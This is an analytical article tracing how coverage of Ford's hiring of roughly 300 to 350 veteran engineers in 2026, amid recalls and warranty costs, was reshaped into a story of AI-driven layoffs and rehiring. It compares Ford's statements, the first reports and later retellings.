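# How news coverage turned Ford's hiring of veteran engineers into a story of reversed AI layoffs

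## Ford's quality problems and the June 2026 press call

In June 2026 the US carmaker Ford said it had hired some 300 to 350 veteran engineers over about three years because artificial intelligence (AI) and automated quality checks had not done enough on their own. Many news outlets soon reported instead that Ford had fired its engineers, handed their work to AI and then quickly had to rehire them.

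The second version appeared on the technology site BGR, in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026). It depends on Ford having made AI layoffs, meaning dismissals made so that AI could do the work. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts for other reasons do not count. It also describes the engineers as rehired, but only some had worked for Ford before, and others came from suppliers, as *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* reported in Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026). Ford calls these engineers technical specialists, and they are known inside the company as "gray beards". They review designs, mentor junior staff and help to train AI tools.

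Both versions start from the same trouble: Ford's vehicles needed too many repairs.

### Recalls

A US recall begins when a manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard, and reports this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2023, Ford had the most recalls of any passenger carmaker, with 56 covering 5.7 million vehicles, although Honda recalled more vehicles, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto Warranty Annual Reports* (2024). In 2024, after investigating Ford's handling of recalls, NHTSA fined the company $165 million, which was the second-largest civil penalty in the agency's history, according to Fox Business' *Ford issues record 103 safety recalls in 2025* (2025).

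The coverage gives several recall totals for 2025, which differ almost entirely because they were counted on different dates. Rogelberg gives 90 as of July, and The Auto Wire's *Ford Sets New Recall Record in 2025* (2025) gives 89 for the same month. MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* (2025) gives a running count of 94, which must date from before about the end of August, because Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record* (2025) had already reached 103 with a third of the year left.

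Carscoops counted 153 recalls in 2025 for Ford and its sibling brand Lincoln, covering 12.93 million vehicles. *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 2025*, which lists each recall, also comes to 153, so that is the better figure. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (2025) gives 152, based on NHTSA data, but it was apparently published before the year ended, and one late recall would explain the difference.

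Either total is roughly double the old record of 77, which General Motors set in 2014 amid a scandal over faulty ignition switches. Chrysler, next after Ford in 2025, had 53. (Carscoops also mentions 89 recalls as a record from an earlier full year. That looks like the July 2025 count under the wrong date, since Kelley Blue Book has Ford passing 77 only in mid-2025.)

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), which does not give totals by manufacturer, reports 891 vehicle recalls across all manufacturers in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Ford therefore accounted for about one in six recalls and more than two fifths of the vehicles. It also accounted for 17 of the 45 recent recalls that still had no repair available in February 2026, more than 60 days after the manufacturer's report.

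Still, a recall count is a poor measure of how well Ford was building vehicles in 2025. Most of the 94 recalls that MENA TECH counted were for vehicles from before 2023. AutoGuide's *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* explained that about 40 of the year's recalls involved software fixes that were incomplete or that Ford could not verify. Ford's management argues that the high number reflects a more aggressive approach to recalls, but this argument serves Ford's interests, and the count alone cannot show whether it is true.

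### Warranty costs

Defects also cost Ford money through ordinary warranty repairs, which it reports together with recall costs. In Fortune, Rogelberg wrote that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. The figure probably comes from a June 2024 Bloomberg report, which Braga (2024) summarised in *Ford Will Hold New Maverick, Bronco Sport Deliveries to Stave Off Recalls*. The summary gives $4.8 billion for 2023, roughly 4% of Ford's automotive revenue and about three times the industry's rate. Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto Warranty Annual Reports* (2025) uses Ford's own accounts and lists $4.78 billion in total warranty claims paid for 2023. Fortune's amount is therefore right, but it is for 2023 and covers all warranty claims, not just recalls.

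Ford's warranty costs kept rising, reaching $5.83 billion in 2024. Its share price fell 18% in one day after that year's second-quarter results. Net income for the quarter was down 4.7% from a year earlier, and warranty costs reduced the combustion-engine business's earnings, according to ABC News' *Ford 2Q net income falls 4.7% as pretax profits drop* (2024).

There has been some improvement since, but little of it is visible in the annual accounts. In the note *Commitments and Contingencies* to its 2025 accounts, Ford reported warranty payments of $5.73 billion, about $100 million less than in 2024. It set aside $8.97 billion for future repairs, including corrections to old estimates, compared with $8.98 billion in 2024. Its reserve grew from $14.0 billion to $17.2 billion during 2025. Payments in the first quarter of 2026 were $1.49 billion, 2.1% more than in the same quarter of 2025,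 according to OpenCapital's *Standard and Extended Product Warranty Accrual, Decrease for Payments*.

Ford's executives describe a stronger recovery. In Ford's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025, finance chief Sherry House said that quarter's warranty costs were $450 million lower than the year before, and in June 2026 chief executive Jim Farley spoke of savings in the hundreds of millions. Accounting may explain part of the difference. In July 2025, Ford (2025) announced a fuel-injector repair costing about $570 million and said it would treat the expense as a special item, which companies leave out of the adjusted profit they discuss with investors.

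Rogelberg also wrote in Fortune that Ford expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, but Ford paid more than that in warranty claims in the first three months of the year alone. On the 2025 call, House gave $1 billion as the planned cost improvement for 2026, which the article may have mistaken for the total cost.

Ford had publicly named weak engineering as a cause of its quality problems more than two years before it told reporters about the veteran engineers in June 2026. At an investor conference in February 2024, Farley said that capability had "atrophied" in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, according to Axios' *Ford CEO admits "big" regret over quality issues* (2024). Ford had just recorded $1.9 billion in excess warranty costs for 2023.

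### What Ford's AI did, and since when

Ford used AI to improve quality on the assembly line, where cameras check parts, and in vehicle design, where it fed design requirements into AI tools. The cameras are much better documented.

Ford's vision systems use cameras and image-recognition software to check parts and connections on the line. The older one is the Mobile AI Vision System, or MAIVS. A smartphone at a workstation photographs, for example, an electrical connector, and software that Ford has trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies returns a pass or a fail. After a fail, the operator can correct the part on the spot. WardsAuto (2026) quoted a Ford manager as saying that reseating a loose connector takes a second at the workstation but can take several hours once the vehicle has reached the end of the line. According to WardsAuto, the system uses technology from IBM, which began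 working with Ford in 2020. WardsAuto also reports that the cameras have carried out 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems that a worker might have missed. These are Ford's own figures, and they do not show how many of the problems a worker would in fact have missed.

MAIVS was in use before January 2024, the launch date MENA TECH gives. It performed more than 60 million inspections in 2023, according to Bend Bulletin's *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (2024). In January 2024, one transmission plant, Van Dyke in Michigan, installed it to check a rubber seal in oil pumps. Rejected pumps there fell from 26 in December to zero in March. Ford gave IBM an award for the inspection technology in 2021, so MAIVS or a predecessor was in use by then.

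Ford introduced AiTriz later, in December 2024. MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven Precision* also places its introduction at the end of 2024. The system is named after its developer in Spain, Beatriz García Colado. It analyses live video rather than still pictures, which MAIVS uses, so it can cope with a worker walking past the camera. It detects deviations down to a millimetre. During 2025 Ford had AiTriz at 35 stations and MAIVS at about 700.

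On Ford's earnings call of 23 October 2025 (Ford, 2025), chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said the company had added 900 AI-powered cameras across its plants. He did not name a system, but the number is close to the 735 stations of MAIVS and AiTriz, so he was probably describing the growth of that programme rather than a third product. By June 2026, Ford was telling Fortune that it had more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants.

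Ford used AI differently in design, expecting it to produce high-quality results from existing design requirements, according to Moore (2026) in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, published in Assembly magazine. HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver* also mentions both the cameras and the use of design requirements. Neither article gives a date for when the design work with AI began. This gap in the chronology matters because on the June call, Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, called this use of AI a mistake. Galhotra's complaint about automated quality systems was broader and could also cover the cameras.

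The hiring had gone on for three years by June 2026, so it began around the middle of 2023. MAIVS was already in Ford's plants by then, AiTriz arrived roughly halfway through, and the 900 cameras came up on the earnings call near the end of the hiring. Ford was adding cameras and people in the same years, sometimes in the same building. WardsAuto reported that, for the 2026 Expedition, the Kentucky Truck Plant took on 203 inspectors and six times as many AI inspection tools as for the previous year's model launch.

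### First place in the J.D. Power survey

A good result in the Initial Quality Study prompted Ford's June 2026 announcement. The study is a yearly US survey by J.D. Power, a market research company, of problems that owners report in the first 90 days. The score is the number of problems per 100 vehicles, so lower is better. For the 2026 edition, 78,514 buyers and lessees of new vehicles responded, and J.D. Power added data on repair visits to dealers.

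Ford came first among mass-market brands with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, ahead of Nissan at 156 and Buick at 162, according to J.D. Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality, JD Power Finds* (2026). The mass-market average was 177, and Porsche had the best score of any brand at 138. Ford (2026) reported 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than in 2025, which puts its 2025 score at 193, slightly worse than that year's industry average of 192. The industry as a whole improved by 17 problems per 100 vehicles in 2026, so Ford improved far more than the general trend would explain.

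In 2025 Ford had ranked tenth among mainstream brands, according to *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026), published by Yahoo Finance. Ford's release gives its 2023 rank among mainstream brands as 15th in the main text and 16th in the questions and answers below it. Among all brands, including luxury ones, Ford rose from 23rd in 2023 to ninth in 2024. It must have slipped in 2025, because a brand ranked tenth among mainstream brands cannot rank higher than tenth overall.

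Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026) found Ford's first place surprising because the company led the industry in recalls. The survey and recalls measure different things, which helps explain the contrast. The survey covers a new vehicle's first three months and counts minor problems such as a badly placed cupholder or a phone that will not connect. Recalls deal with safety, and Galhotra told investors in 2025 that they peak in a vehicle's third to fifth year. A 2022 Ford can therefore be recalled in the same month that the buyer of a 2026 model reports no problems.

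The survey cannot show how much of the gain came from the veteran engineers. Ford's release lists them alongside a reorganisation in 2023, the replacement of about two thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial system, earlier work with suppliers, vision systems in the plants and far more software testing. Ford had also begun holding new vehicles back for extra checks in 2024. Braga reported that more than 60,000 F-150 pickups waited on factory lots and that, according to Ford, the checks prevented 12 recalls.

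### The call and the articles

Ford told the hiring story as part of its publicity for the survey. Its executives spoke to reporters on Wednesday 24 June 2026, the day before J.D. Power published the ranking. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* gives the weekday, citing Bloomberg. The executives made the admission about AI on this call. The release of 25 June mentions AI only as a help, describing cameras on the plant floor.

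Bloomberg's report also appeared on 25 June. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists articles by Business Insider and Inc. from the same day. An article counts as a first report if the outlet heard Ford's executives or questioned the company itself, and as a retelling if it draws on other outlets and adds no reporting of its own. Fortune's article did not appear until 29 June, but it still counts as a first report because Rogelberg had statements from Ford.

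By then the story had already begun to shift. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026), published on The Next Web on 26 June, used "rehired" for the whole group. The BBC's report was out by 29 June, when Cabili cited it, and Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* was also online by that date. "AI layoffs" followed on 1 July in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026), from the local television station FOX 2 Detroit. Bradley's article on BGR and Black Enterprise's *AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion* (Hill, 2026) both date from 6 July, twelve days after the call.

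## What Ford and the first reports said

Ford described the hiring on a press call on 24 June 2026, in a release the next day, and in a written statement for news outlets, all within about a week. Its wording differed each time, and some of the later disagreement about who these engineers were stems from those differences.

### The press call

Most outlets quoted Poon's admission that Ford had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and feeding it the existing design requirements "would produce a high-quality product". Design requirements are the written conditions a part must meet, such as the load it must carry or the temperatures it must withstand. He also said AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it", according to Fox Business, which took his remarks from Bloomberg.

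Outlets differ on one word of Poon's admission. Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars* (2026) and TechSpot, which both relied on The Verge, quote him as speaking of "adjusting" the design requirements. Fox Business, which relied on Bloomberg, and Pickup Truck Talk, which relied on Business Insider, have "ingesting". He probably said "ingesting", because that version comes from two newsrooms and because he was referring to requirements "that we had". It would mean that Ford gave its existing rules to an AI and trusted the output, whereas "adjusting" would mean that Ford rewrote the rules.

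Poon also said that in earlier years Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers, who "have been with us through many product cycles". Taken literally, this describes engineers who were still at Ford and whose experience the company failed to use. He added that many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools, and that those tools needed training by "the most experienced individuals". He was admitting neglect, and he didn't mention dismissals in either remark.

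Galhotra complained more broadly that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Kavermann, in *Ford moves to rehire veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality*, also quoted him as saying "We brought back technical specialists". This is the closest any Ford executive comes, in the quoted remarks, to saying that the company rehired people.

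Galhotra may have meant by the phrase that individuals returned to Ford, or that Ford revived a type of job it had neglected. The second meaning fits the group as a whole better, because some members came from suppliers and others never left Ford. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (September 2026) lends it a little support by describing the technical specialist as an old idea. Still, some members had worked for Ford before, so both meanings may be partly right.

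Farley talked mainly about money. In the fuller quotation that Rogelberg printed, he said that warranty and recall costs were coming down and that "these" were contributing to savings of hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, an article on the car site Motor1, Rosenholtz wrongly applied the same words to the engineers, as if Farley had credited them with the savings. When Farley explained the better quality to Bloomberg TV, he mentioned the AI vision tools and then gave most of the credit to the "old-fashioned hard work" of Ford's staff in general.

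### The release and the written statement

In its release of 25 June, Ford (2026) described the hiring as part of a "talent refresh", in a passage that also covers the replacement of senior leaders. Ford wrote that managers in Vehicle Engineering had wanted specialised expertise early in the design phase, and that the company had "hired roughly 300 veteran engineers".

The passage contains nothing about AI failing or about former employees. The only people Ford said it had replaced were senior leaders. A journalist who read the release but missed the call would have had no reason to connect the engineers with AI.

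Ford's written statement exists in two versions. A spokesperson told Rogelberg that AI is only as good as the people using it and "that's why we have hired more than 350 experienced tech specialists". In the version that Rosenholtz added to his article on 2 July, Ford said it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Most of the other sentences about AI and the specialists are identical, so Ford evidently edited a single text.

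Ford replaced "hired" with a phrase that includes people who already worked there, so it is wrong to describe the whole group as "350 hired." Ford also changed "that's why" to "this is one reason why," which weakens the link between the limits of AI and the decision to add engineers.

The longer version is probably the later one, since Fortune's article came out on 29 June. By then headlines about rehired engineers were spreading, and Ford had an interest in playing down the idea that it had let valuable people go. But Ford did not invent the promotions for that purpose, because The Verge had already reported on 25 June that the company had hired, promoted or brought back more than 350 engineers, according to a summary of The Verge's article in AInauten News, *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes* (2026).

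Ford's statement also does not rule out rehiring. "New talent" could include someone who worked at Ford for twenty years, left, and returned in 2024. Ford did not say how many such people it hired.

### What Poon said later

Poon returned to the subject in September, in an interview with the trade paper Automotive News. This time he gave a general reason for the change, saying that Ford was struggling with quality "several years ago" and was neither solving problems nor preventing them effectively. Carscoops's quotes from the interview do not mention AI.

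Carscoops linked the trouble to the 2023 launch of the redesigned Super Duty pickup. Hundreds of defects forced Ford to slow production and hold finished trucks for manual inspection, and the company lost $1 billion. The hiring began that same year. A bad launch would have been reason enough to look for experienced engineers, however well Ford's AI tools were working. AI was therefore probably one of several reasons for the hiring, and the sources do not establish that it was the first.

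In June, a commenter under the Pickup Truck Talk article argued that Ford was using AI as a scapegoat for poor engineering. The site's administrator replied that he had not planned to cover the survey result until the story about AI being at fault came out. The commenter had no inside knowledge, but the suspicion is reasonable, because trusting a new technology too much is less embarrassing for a carmaker than designing bad parts. In 2024, however, Farley had admitted to weak engineering without mentioning AI, so Ford had not always avoided the more embarrassing explanation.

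### The four first reports

Bloomberg, The Verge, Business Insider and Fortune all quoted executives who had briefed reporters in the week of the survey. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what Ford said, but not independent confirmation that it is true. The table compares the four reports on five points, using other outlets' accounts of the Bloomberg, Verge and Business Insider reports.

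| | Bloomberg | The Verge | Business Insider | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many | 350 | More than 350 | Roughly 350 | 350; "more than 350" in Ford's statement |
| Over what period | Three years | Not relayed | Not relayed | Three years |
| Where they came from | Some former employees, some supplier staff | Hired, promoted or brought back | "Brought back" | Former employees and supplier staff |
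| Why earlier veterans had left | Left before Ford could use their knowledge; no reason relayed | Left before passing on their knowledge; Poon vague about the reason | Not relayed | Not stated |
| What the AI failed to do | Deliver the expected quality, in design and in quality checks | Avoid errors in production and design | Replace decades of engineering experience | Work well without retraining by experienced engineers |

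The reports differ most on where the engineers came from, which determines whether "rehired" is accurate. There is no real conflict among the four on the number or the period, although Ford's own release has a lower figure.

### Where 300 and 350 come from

Ford gave the figure of "roughly 300" in its release. Fox Business repeated it and credited the company. Moore also wrote "some 300", but said Ford had "rehired" them, a word that does not appear in the release.

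The figure 350 reached most readers through Bloomberg. Quartz used it, and so did CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*, which cited Bloomberg. "More than 350" appears in The Verge's article and in Ford's written statement, so Ford is also a source for that figure.

"More than 300" has the weakest origin, as it comes from neither Ford's release nor its statement. Sunil (2026), in *Ford rehires hundreds of employees as AI strategy backfires*, wrote that Ford had rehired "over 300" engineers. Rosenholtz used the same phrase in the line below his headline, then gave 350 in the article. The phrase is most likely a loose way of writing 350, although a writer could also have misremembered "roughly 300".

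That leaves two figures from Ford, 300 and 350. Ford's wording suggests that they count different groups. In the release, Ford counted engineers it had "hired", and in the longer statement it counted specialists it had added by hiring or promotion. If 300 is the number of outside hires and 350 is the total, about 50 people were promoted from within. Growth over time cannot explain the gap, because The Verge reported more than 350 on the same day that Ford published 300.

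This is plausible, but Ford does not confirm it in either text. The other 50 could also work outside Vehicle Engineering, since the figure of 300 appears in a passage about that department, while the statement covers technical specialists without naming a department. Or the writer of the release may have rounded down. Ford also told Fortune that it had "hired" all 350, so the company used the verb too loosely for it to be strong evidence.

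For most purposes the gap is unimportant. Either figure is about 0.2% of the 169,000 people whom Ford employs worldwide.

The period is more important. Rogelberg, Moore and the outlets that followed Bloomberg all wrote that the engineers joined over the past three years. In its release, Ford gave no period for the hiring, only "the past few years" for the replacement of senior leaders. Spread evenly, 350 people over 36 months is about ten a month. The true pace may have been uneven. Ford talked about the hiring in June 2026, but nothing in the first reports suggests a sudden wave that year.

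### How many of them Ford rehired

Nobody outside Ford can work out from these reports how many of the engineers had worked there before. The sources mention four ways into the group:

- return to Ford after leaving it
- recruitment from a supplier
- recruitment from another carmaker
- promotion from within Ford

No single report lists all four sources of the engineers. Rogelberg described the group as former Ford employees and people from suppliers, and left out promotions. Carscoops, following Automotive News in September, listed other carmakers, suppliers and promotions, but left out former employees. The Verge's article opens by saying that Ford hired experienced technicians, "sometimes bringing back former employees", which makes returning employees only part of the group. Its headline, *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes*, omits that qualification.

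Rosenholtz's and Kavermann's accounts of Bloomberg's report are compatible. According to Rosenholtz, Bloomberg said that "some" of the 350 engineers were former Ford employees. Kavermann wrote that "many" were "former Ford employees and supplier specialists", which counts both groups together. Both accounts would be true if, for example, 40 of the engineers had returned to Ford and 200 had come from suppliers.

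The arithmetic is simple. The number rehired equals the total minus the people from suppliers, the people from other carmakers and the people promoted:

rehired = 350 − suppliers − other carmakers − promotions

The three numbers on the right are unknown. If Ford promoted 50 people and recruited 200 from suppliers and other carmakers, it rehired 100, or 29% of the group. If it promoted 50 but recruited only 50, it rehired 250, or 71%. Both cases fit what the outlets reported.

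The figure of 300 does not help much in working out how many of the engineers were returning employees. If it covers only outside hires, it excludes promotions, but the numbers of returning employees and recruits from suppliers are still unknown. These two groups may also overlap, because an engineer who left Ford for a supplier and later came back belongs to both. Settling the question would therefore take Ford's own count of returning employees, even if a count of recruits from suppliers were published.

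The reports support the claim that Ford rehired some of the 350 engineers, but not all of them. The Verge, Bloomberg and Fortune all reported that some engineers had returned. Ford's statement and Automotive News both included promotions in the total, and promoted engineers had never left the company. The claim that "Ford rehired 350 engineers" is therefore false.

Brogang opens his article for the Australian outlet GoAuto by saying that Ford "rehired hundreds" of engineers and specialists. In the next paragraph he writes, accurately, that Ford brought back, hired or promoted around 350. Because that total includes new hires and promotions, it does not support his claim that hundreds were rehired.

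### Why the earlier veterans had left

Poon said the AI tools were weak because many experienced people had gone before Ford could capture what they knew. Carscoops reported this from The Verge, and Quartz from the BBC. Both wrote that the engineers "left", while Moore, citing Poon, wrote that they "retired or left".

Of these accounts, only Moore's mentions retirement, which would be the natural reason for engineers with decades of service to go. He paraphrased Poon instead of quoting him, so the word may be Moore's own. "Left" could mean that the engineers resigned, took a buyout or lost their jobs. Stan, who relied on The Verge, described Poon as vague on this point, and that vagueness let later writers supply a reason.

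Poon's account is clearer about the order of events than about the reasons. Engineers left and took their knowledge with them, and the AI tools then performed badly because nobody had trained them on that knowledge. In the story of AI layoffs, Ford adopts AI first and the engineers leave because of it, but Poon's quoted remarks do not describe that sequence.

His account leaves open whether Ford pushed some of these people out for other reasons. In September Carscoops blamed the loss of expertise on a restructuring that began in 2019, but that was the site's own explanation, not a quotation from Poon.

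### What the AI failed to do

Poon and Galhotra were disappointed in different things: Poon in the use of AI for design, Galhotra in automated quality systems generally.

TechSpot, drawing on The Verge, gave the fullest explanation of the problem in design. Veteran engineers learn much of what they know by working through one vehicle programme after another, and often nobody writes it down, so it never entered the data that Ford used to train its tools. For instance, a requirement might specify how much force a latch must withstand without mentioning that a similar latch once jammed when road salt got into it. An engineer who dealt with the earlier latch would know to ask about salt, but an AI tool that has only the requirement can approve a design that meets it and still fails on the road.

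This explains why Ford hired people instead of buying a better model. If the missing knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, Ford has to find the engineers before it can improve the data.

Some outlets described failures on the factory floor, for which there is less evidence. The Verge's opening refers to errors made by "the company's robots". CBT News wrote that Ford's automated systems and 900 AI cameras "missed defects that experienced engineers caught". That goes further than Galhotra's quoted complaint that Ford was not getting the results it wanted. Ford did not have 900 cameras until late in the hiring, so the figure cannot describe the equipment that first disappointed the company. Neither Poon nor Galhotra was quoted naming a tool, vehicle or defect that AI had got wrong, so the size of the failure is impossible to judge.

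Ford's executives also pointed to causes other than AI. According to TechSpot, they said software, hardware, manufacturing and supply chain teams had often worked in isolation and found defects late. In the release, Ford traced the need for closer cooperation to the pandemic, when engineers began working remotely just as vehicles were becoming more dependent on software.

Ford also kept using AI. Carscoops, citing The Verge, reported that the company uses more than 100,000 AI-powered tests to check how vehicle software handles unusual situations. Engineers can rerun them quickly after a late code change. A separate team of 40 people works on software quality.

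In August, in Ford's *I'm the VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering. For Me, Quality is Personal* (2026), Poon described a task at which he considers AI better than people. Engine and transmission tests produce hundreds of complicated traces a day, and people struggle to spot one that differs slightly from the rest. AI can learn what a normal trace looks like and flag the exceptions. Testing gives AI many measurements to compare against, and the contrast helps clarify what went wrong in design, where, by Poon's account, Ford had given it requirements but left out the experience.

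### What the technical specialists do

The specialists' main task is to find faults in a design before Ford builds it. In the release, Ford called them "internal auditors" who run mandatory weekly design reviews. At each review, engineers present a part or system and the specialists look for ways it could fail. Changes are still cheap at this stage, before the drawings go to the factory. A flaw found during production may require new tooling, and one found after the vehicle is sold may require a recall.

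Ford also wrote that the specialists are "free from daily production schedules". An engineer who has to deliver a part by a fixed date has a reason to hope that a doubtful design will work, while a reviewer without that deadline can more easily insist on a change. The reviews are also "mandatory", which matters because a team under pressure would be tempted to skip a voluntary review.

Each specialist covers a particular field. The September Carscoops article gives the only concrete example of their work in these accounts. Samuel Matt, a technical specialist, and his team were working on a new option for the Explorer, a sport utility vehicle. During early testing, they found that part of the manual tailgate closure did not work, before the vehicle launched with the option. This is a single example chosen by Ford, so it shows the kind of work the specialists do but not how often they succeed.

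They also mentor younger engineers, some of whom had been struggling to maintain quality, according to Carscoops, and they work on the AI tools. Rogelberg wrote that they "reprogram" the tools, which may suggest that they write code. TechSpot described the work as deciding how Ford collects and interprets data and feeds it into its models. That is a more likely job for someone whose expertise is in transmissions or door latches, though some specialists may do both.

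Rosenholtz drew a gloomier conclusion from the training duties, writing that Ford had brought people back temporarily "to train their own replacements". Ford's statement does not support this. The company said the specialists work alongside newer staff and are "teaching the next generation", and did not describe the jobs as temporary. Knowledge that the specialists put into an AI tool could one day reduce the need for them, but this was Rosenholtz's prediction, and Ford had announced no such plan.

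Bloomberg's headline called these engineers quality inspectors, and Brogang likewise compared the AI systems with "experienced human inspectors". The label is understandable because Ford itself spoke of auditors, who also check other people's work. A quality inspector in a car plant normally examines parts or vehicles that already exist, and can reject a badly fitted hose. A technical specialist can ask why the design allows the hose to be fitted badly. Galhotra described the specialists as looking for failure points "before a part ever reaches the plant floor", and so before an inspector would examine it.

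Ford does employ inspectors, such as the 203 at the Kentucky Truck Plant, but nothing in the reports connects them with the 350 specialists. Calling both groups "inspectors" also makes it sound more plausible than it is that AI had replaced the specialists. AI cameras do some of a human inspector's work, so a reader who hears that Ford "rehired inspectors" will easily assume that the cameras had taken their jobs. But a camera that checks whether a connector is in place does not do the work of an engineer who runs a design review.

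## How retellings introduced firing and speed

The claim that Ford fired its engineers appeared on the same day as the first reports. On 25 June 2026, when Bloomberg, The Verge and Business Insider published theirs, the technology site Gadget Review ran the headline "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back". The headline and its date come from the OECD's list of articles about the case. None of the executives quoted from the press call had described Ford dismissing engineers, giving their work to AI and then rehiring the same people.

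The strongest wording appeared on the first day, and some articles from July are more accurate than some from June. The dates therefore do not fit the idea that the story got worse gradually, with each outlet exaggerating the one before. The date of Gadget Review's wording is slightly uncertain because an outlet can change a headline after publication, but Neowin, another technology site, had a similar headline a day later.

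The OECD lists eleven headlines from 25 and 26 June. In nine of them, Ford rehires engineers, hires them back or brings them back. Only Gadget Review's headline includes the word "fired". Neowin's is "Ford execs say they made a mistake when they replaced human engineers with AI". The mistake Ford's executives actually admitted was believing that AI would produce good vehicles from existing design requirements.

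The same week, Inc. wrote that Ford "Had to Hire More Humans to Fix It". This wording is safer because it is true no matter how many of the engineers had worked for Ford before.

Later retellings do not seem to have copied Gadget Review. Those that cite a source cite Bloomberg, The Verge, the BBC or People magazine. Their writers could have taken the firing claim from a website or social media post without crediting it, but it is at least as likely that several of them read "rehired" and separately concluded that the engineers had been fired.

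### Seven retellings compared

The table lists seven retellings by date. They include *Ford re-hires fired engineers after AI fails to meet expectations* (2026), from the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba, and an article by AfroTech, which covers technology and business for Black readers. The entry for Gadget Review contains only the information the OECD lists.

In the table, a page title is the text a browser shows in its tab, and a description is a sentence publishers supply for search engines and social media link previews. Both can differ from the headline and the article, and many people see only these.

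| Outlet | Date (2026) | Source credited | Number | Fired or replaced? | Time span | Do headline and body agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget Review | 25 June | Not listed | Not listed | "Fired" in the headline | None in the headline | Not listed |
| Tom's Guide | By 29 June | Bloomberg | More than 300 | "Replaced" in the headline, "laid-off" in the body | None | Yes, both imply AI layoffs |
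| Al Bawaba | 30 June | Bloomberg | Over 300 | "Fired" in the headline, "fire" in the body | None | Yes |
| FOX 2 Detroit (Ziegler) | 1 July | The Verge and Bloomberg | 300 | "Layoffs" in the headline | None in the headline or description | The headline has "AI layoffs", the page title "reported layoffs" |
| BGR (Bradley) | 6 July | Bloomberg | 350 | "Replaced" in the headline, "fired" in the description | "Pretty quickly" in the headline | No, the body documents neither firing nor speed |
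| Black Enterprise (Hill) | 6 July | BBC | 300 | "Replaced" in the page title only | None in the headline or page title | The headline does, but the page title does not |
| AfroTech | Undated | BBC | More than 300 | "Replaced" in the web address only | None | The web address does not match the body |

Tom's Guide and Al Bawaba name Bloomberg as the original source, but they were probably working from the BBC's article or something based on it. Both credit Bloomberg with "more than 300" or "over 300" engineers, although Bloomberg's figure was 350, and both print a remark by Galhotra about 900 cameras that AfroTech took from the BBC. If they were using the BBC's material, writers with the same information chose "left" in one article and "fired" in another, although the table might suggest that the talk of firing came from Bloomberg's report.

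### BGR's article

The full headline of Bradley's article is "Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back Pretty Quickly". The page's description begins by claiming that Ford "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI", but the word "fired" does not appear in the article itself.

In the body of the article, Bradley credited Bloomberg for the claim that Ford had "attempted to replace a number of its human engineers with AI". He did not say how many engineers lost their jobs or when. He then wrote that Ford had hired 350 experienced quality inspectors, "many of whom had previously been with the company". This is close to what other outlets relay from Bloomberg, but it contradicts his headline, in which Ford hired back the same people it had replaced.

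The evidence for speed is even weaker. Bradley did not mention that Ford hired the engineers over three years. The only starting point he gave was Ford's third-quarter earnings call on 23 October 2025, at which, he wrote, the company "announced a broad transition to AI". The press call about the engineers came eight months later. Readers who assume that Ford began using AI at the first call and changed its mind at the second will think "pretty quickly" is accurate.

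Ford had been adding the specialists since about the middle of 2023. If it added them at an even pace, around 270 of the 350 were already at work when Galhotra told investors about the cameras on the earnings call. He was giving a progress report, and Bradley himself wrote that Ford had "already begun" to deploy AI by then.

His timetable is also implausible, because Ford would have had eight months to remove its engineers, build worse vehicles, notice the damage, recruit 350 people and come first in a survey of new owners.

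Under the subheading "The rush to profit at the expense of quality", Bradley blamed Ford's quality problems on its hurry to adopt a "buzzword technology". No executive he quoted mentioned profit as a motive. He ended by asking what would happen to the engineers once AI had absorbed their expertise. This leads readers to expect another round of dismissals, although he had not documented an earlier one.

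Bradley may not be responsible for the most misleading words. According to BGR's page data, someone else approved the headline. The source of the idea is listed as NewzDash, a service that shows publishers which news topics are attracting searches. An editor shortening "attempted to replace a number of its human engineers" could easily have arrived at "fired" without any new information.

### How "left" became "fired"

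Poon told reporters that many experienced people had left before Ford could put their knowledge into its AI tools. Most outlets kept the verb "left", including Carscoops in *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans*, which follows The Verge, and Boing Boing in *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings*.

CBT News changed the sentence slightly, writing that, according to Poon, Ford "let go of its experienced engineers before their knowledge could train the AI". The order of events is the same, but now Ford is the one acting. The writer may have meant only that Ford failed to keep the engineers, but in an article about jobs, most readers will understand "let go of" as dismissal.

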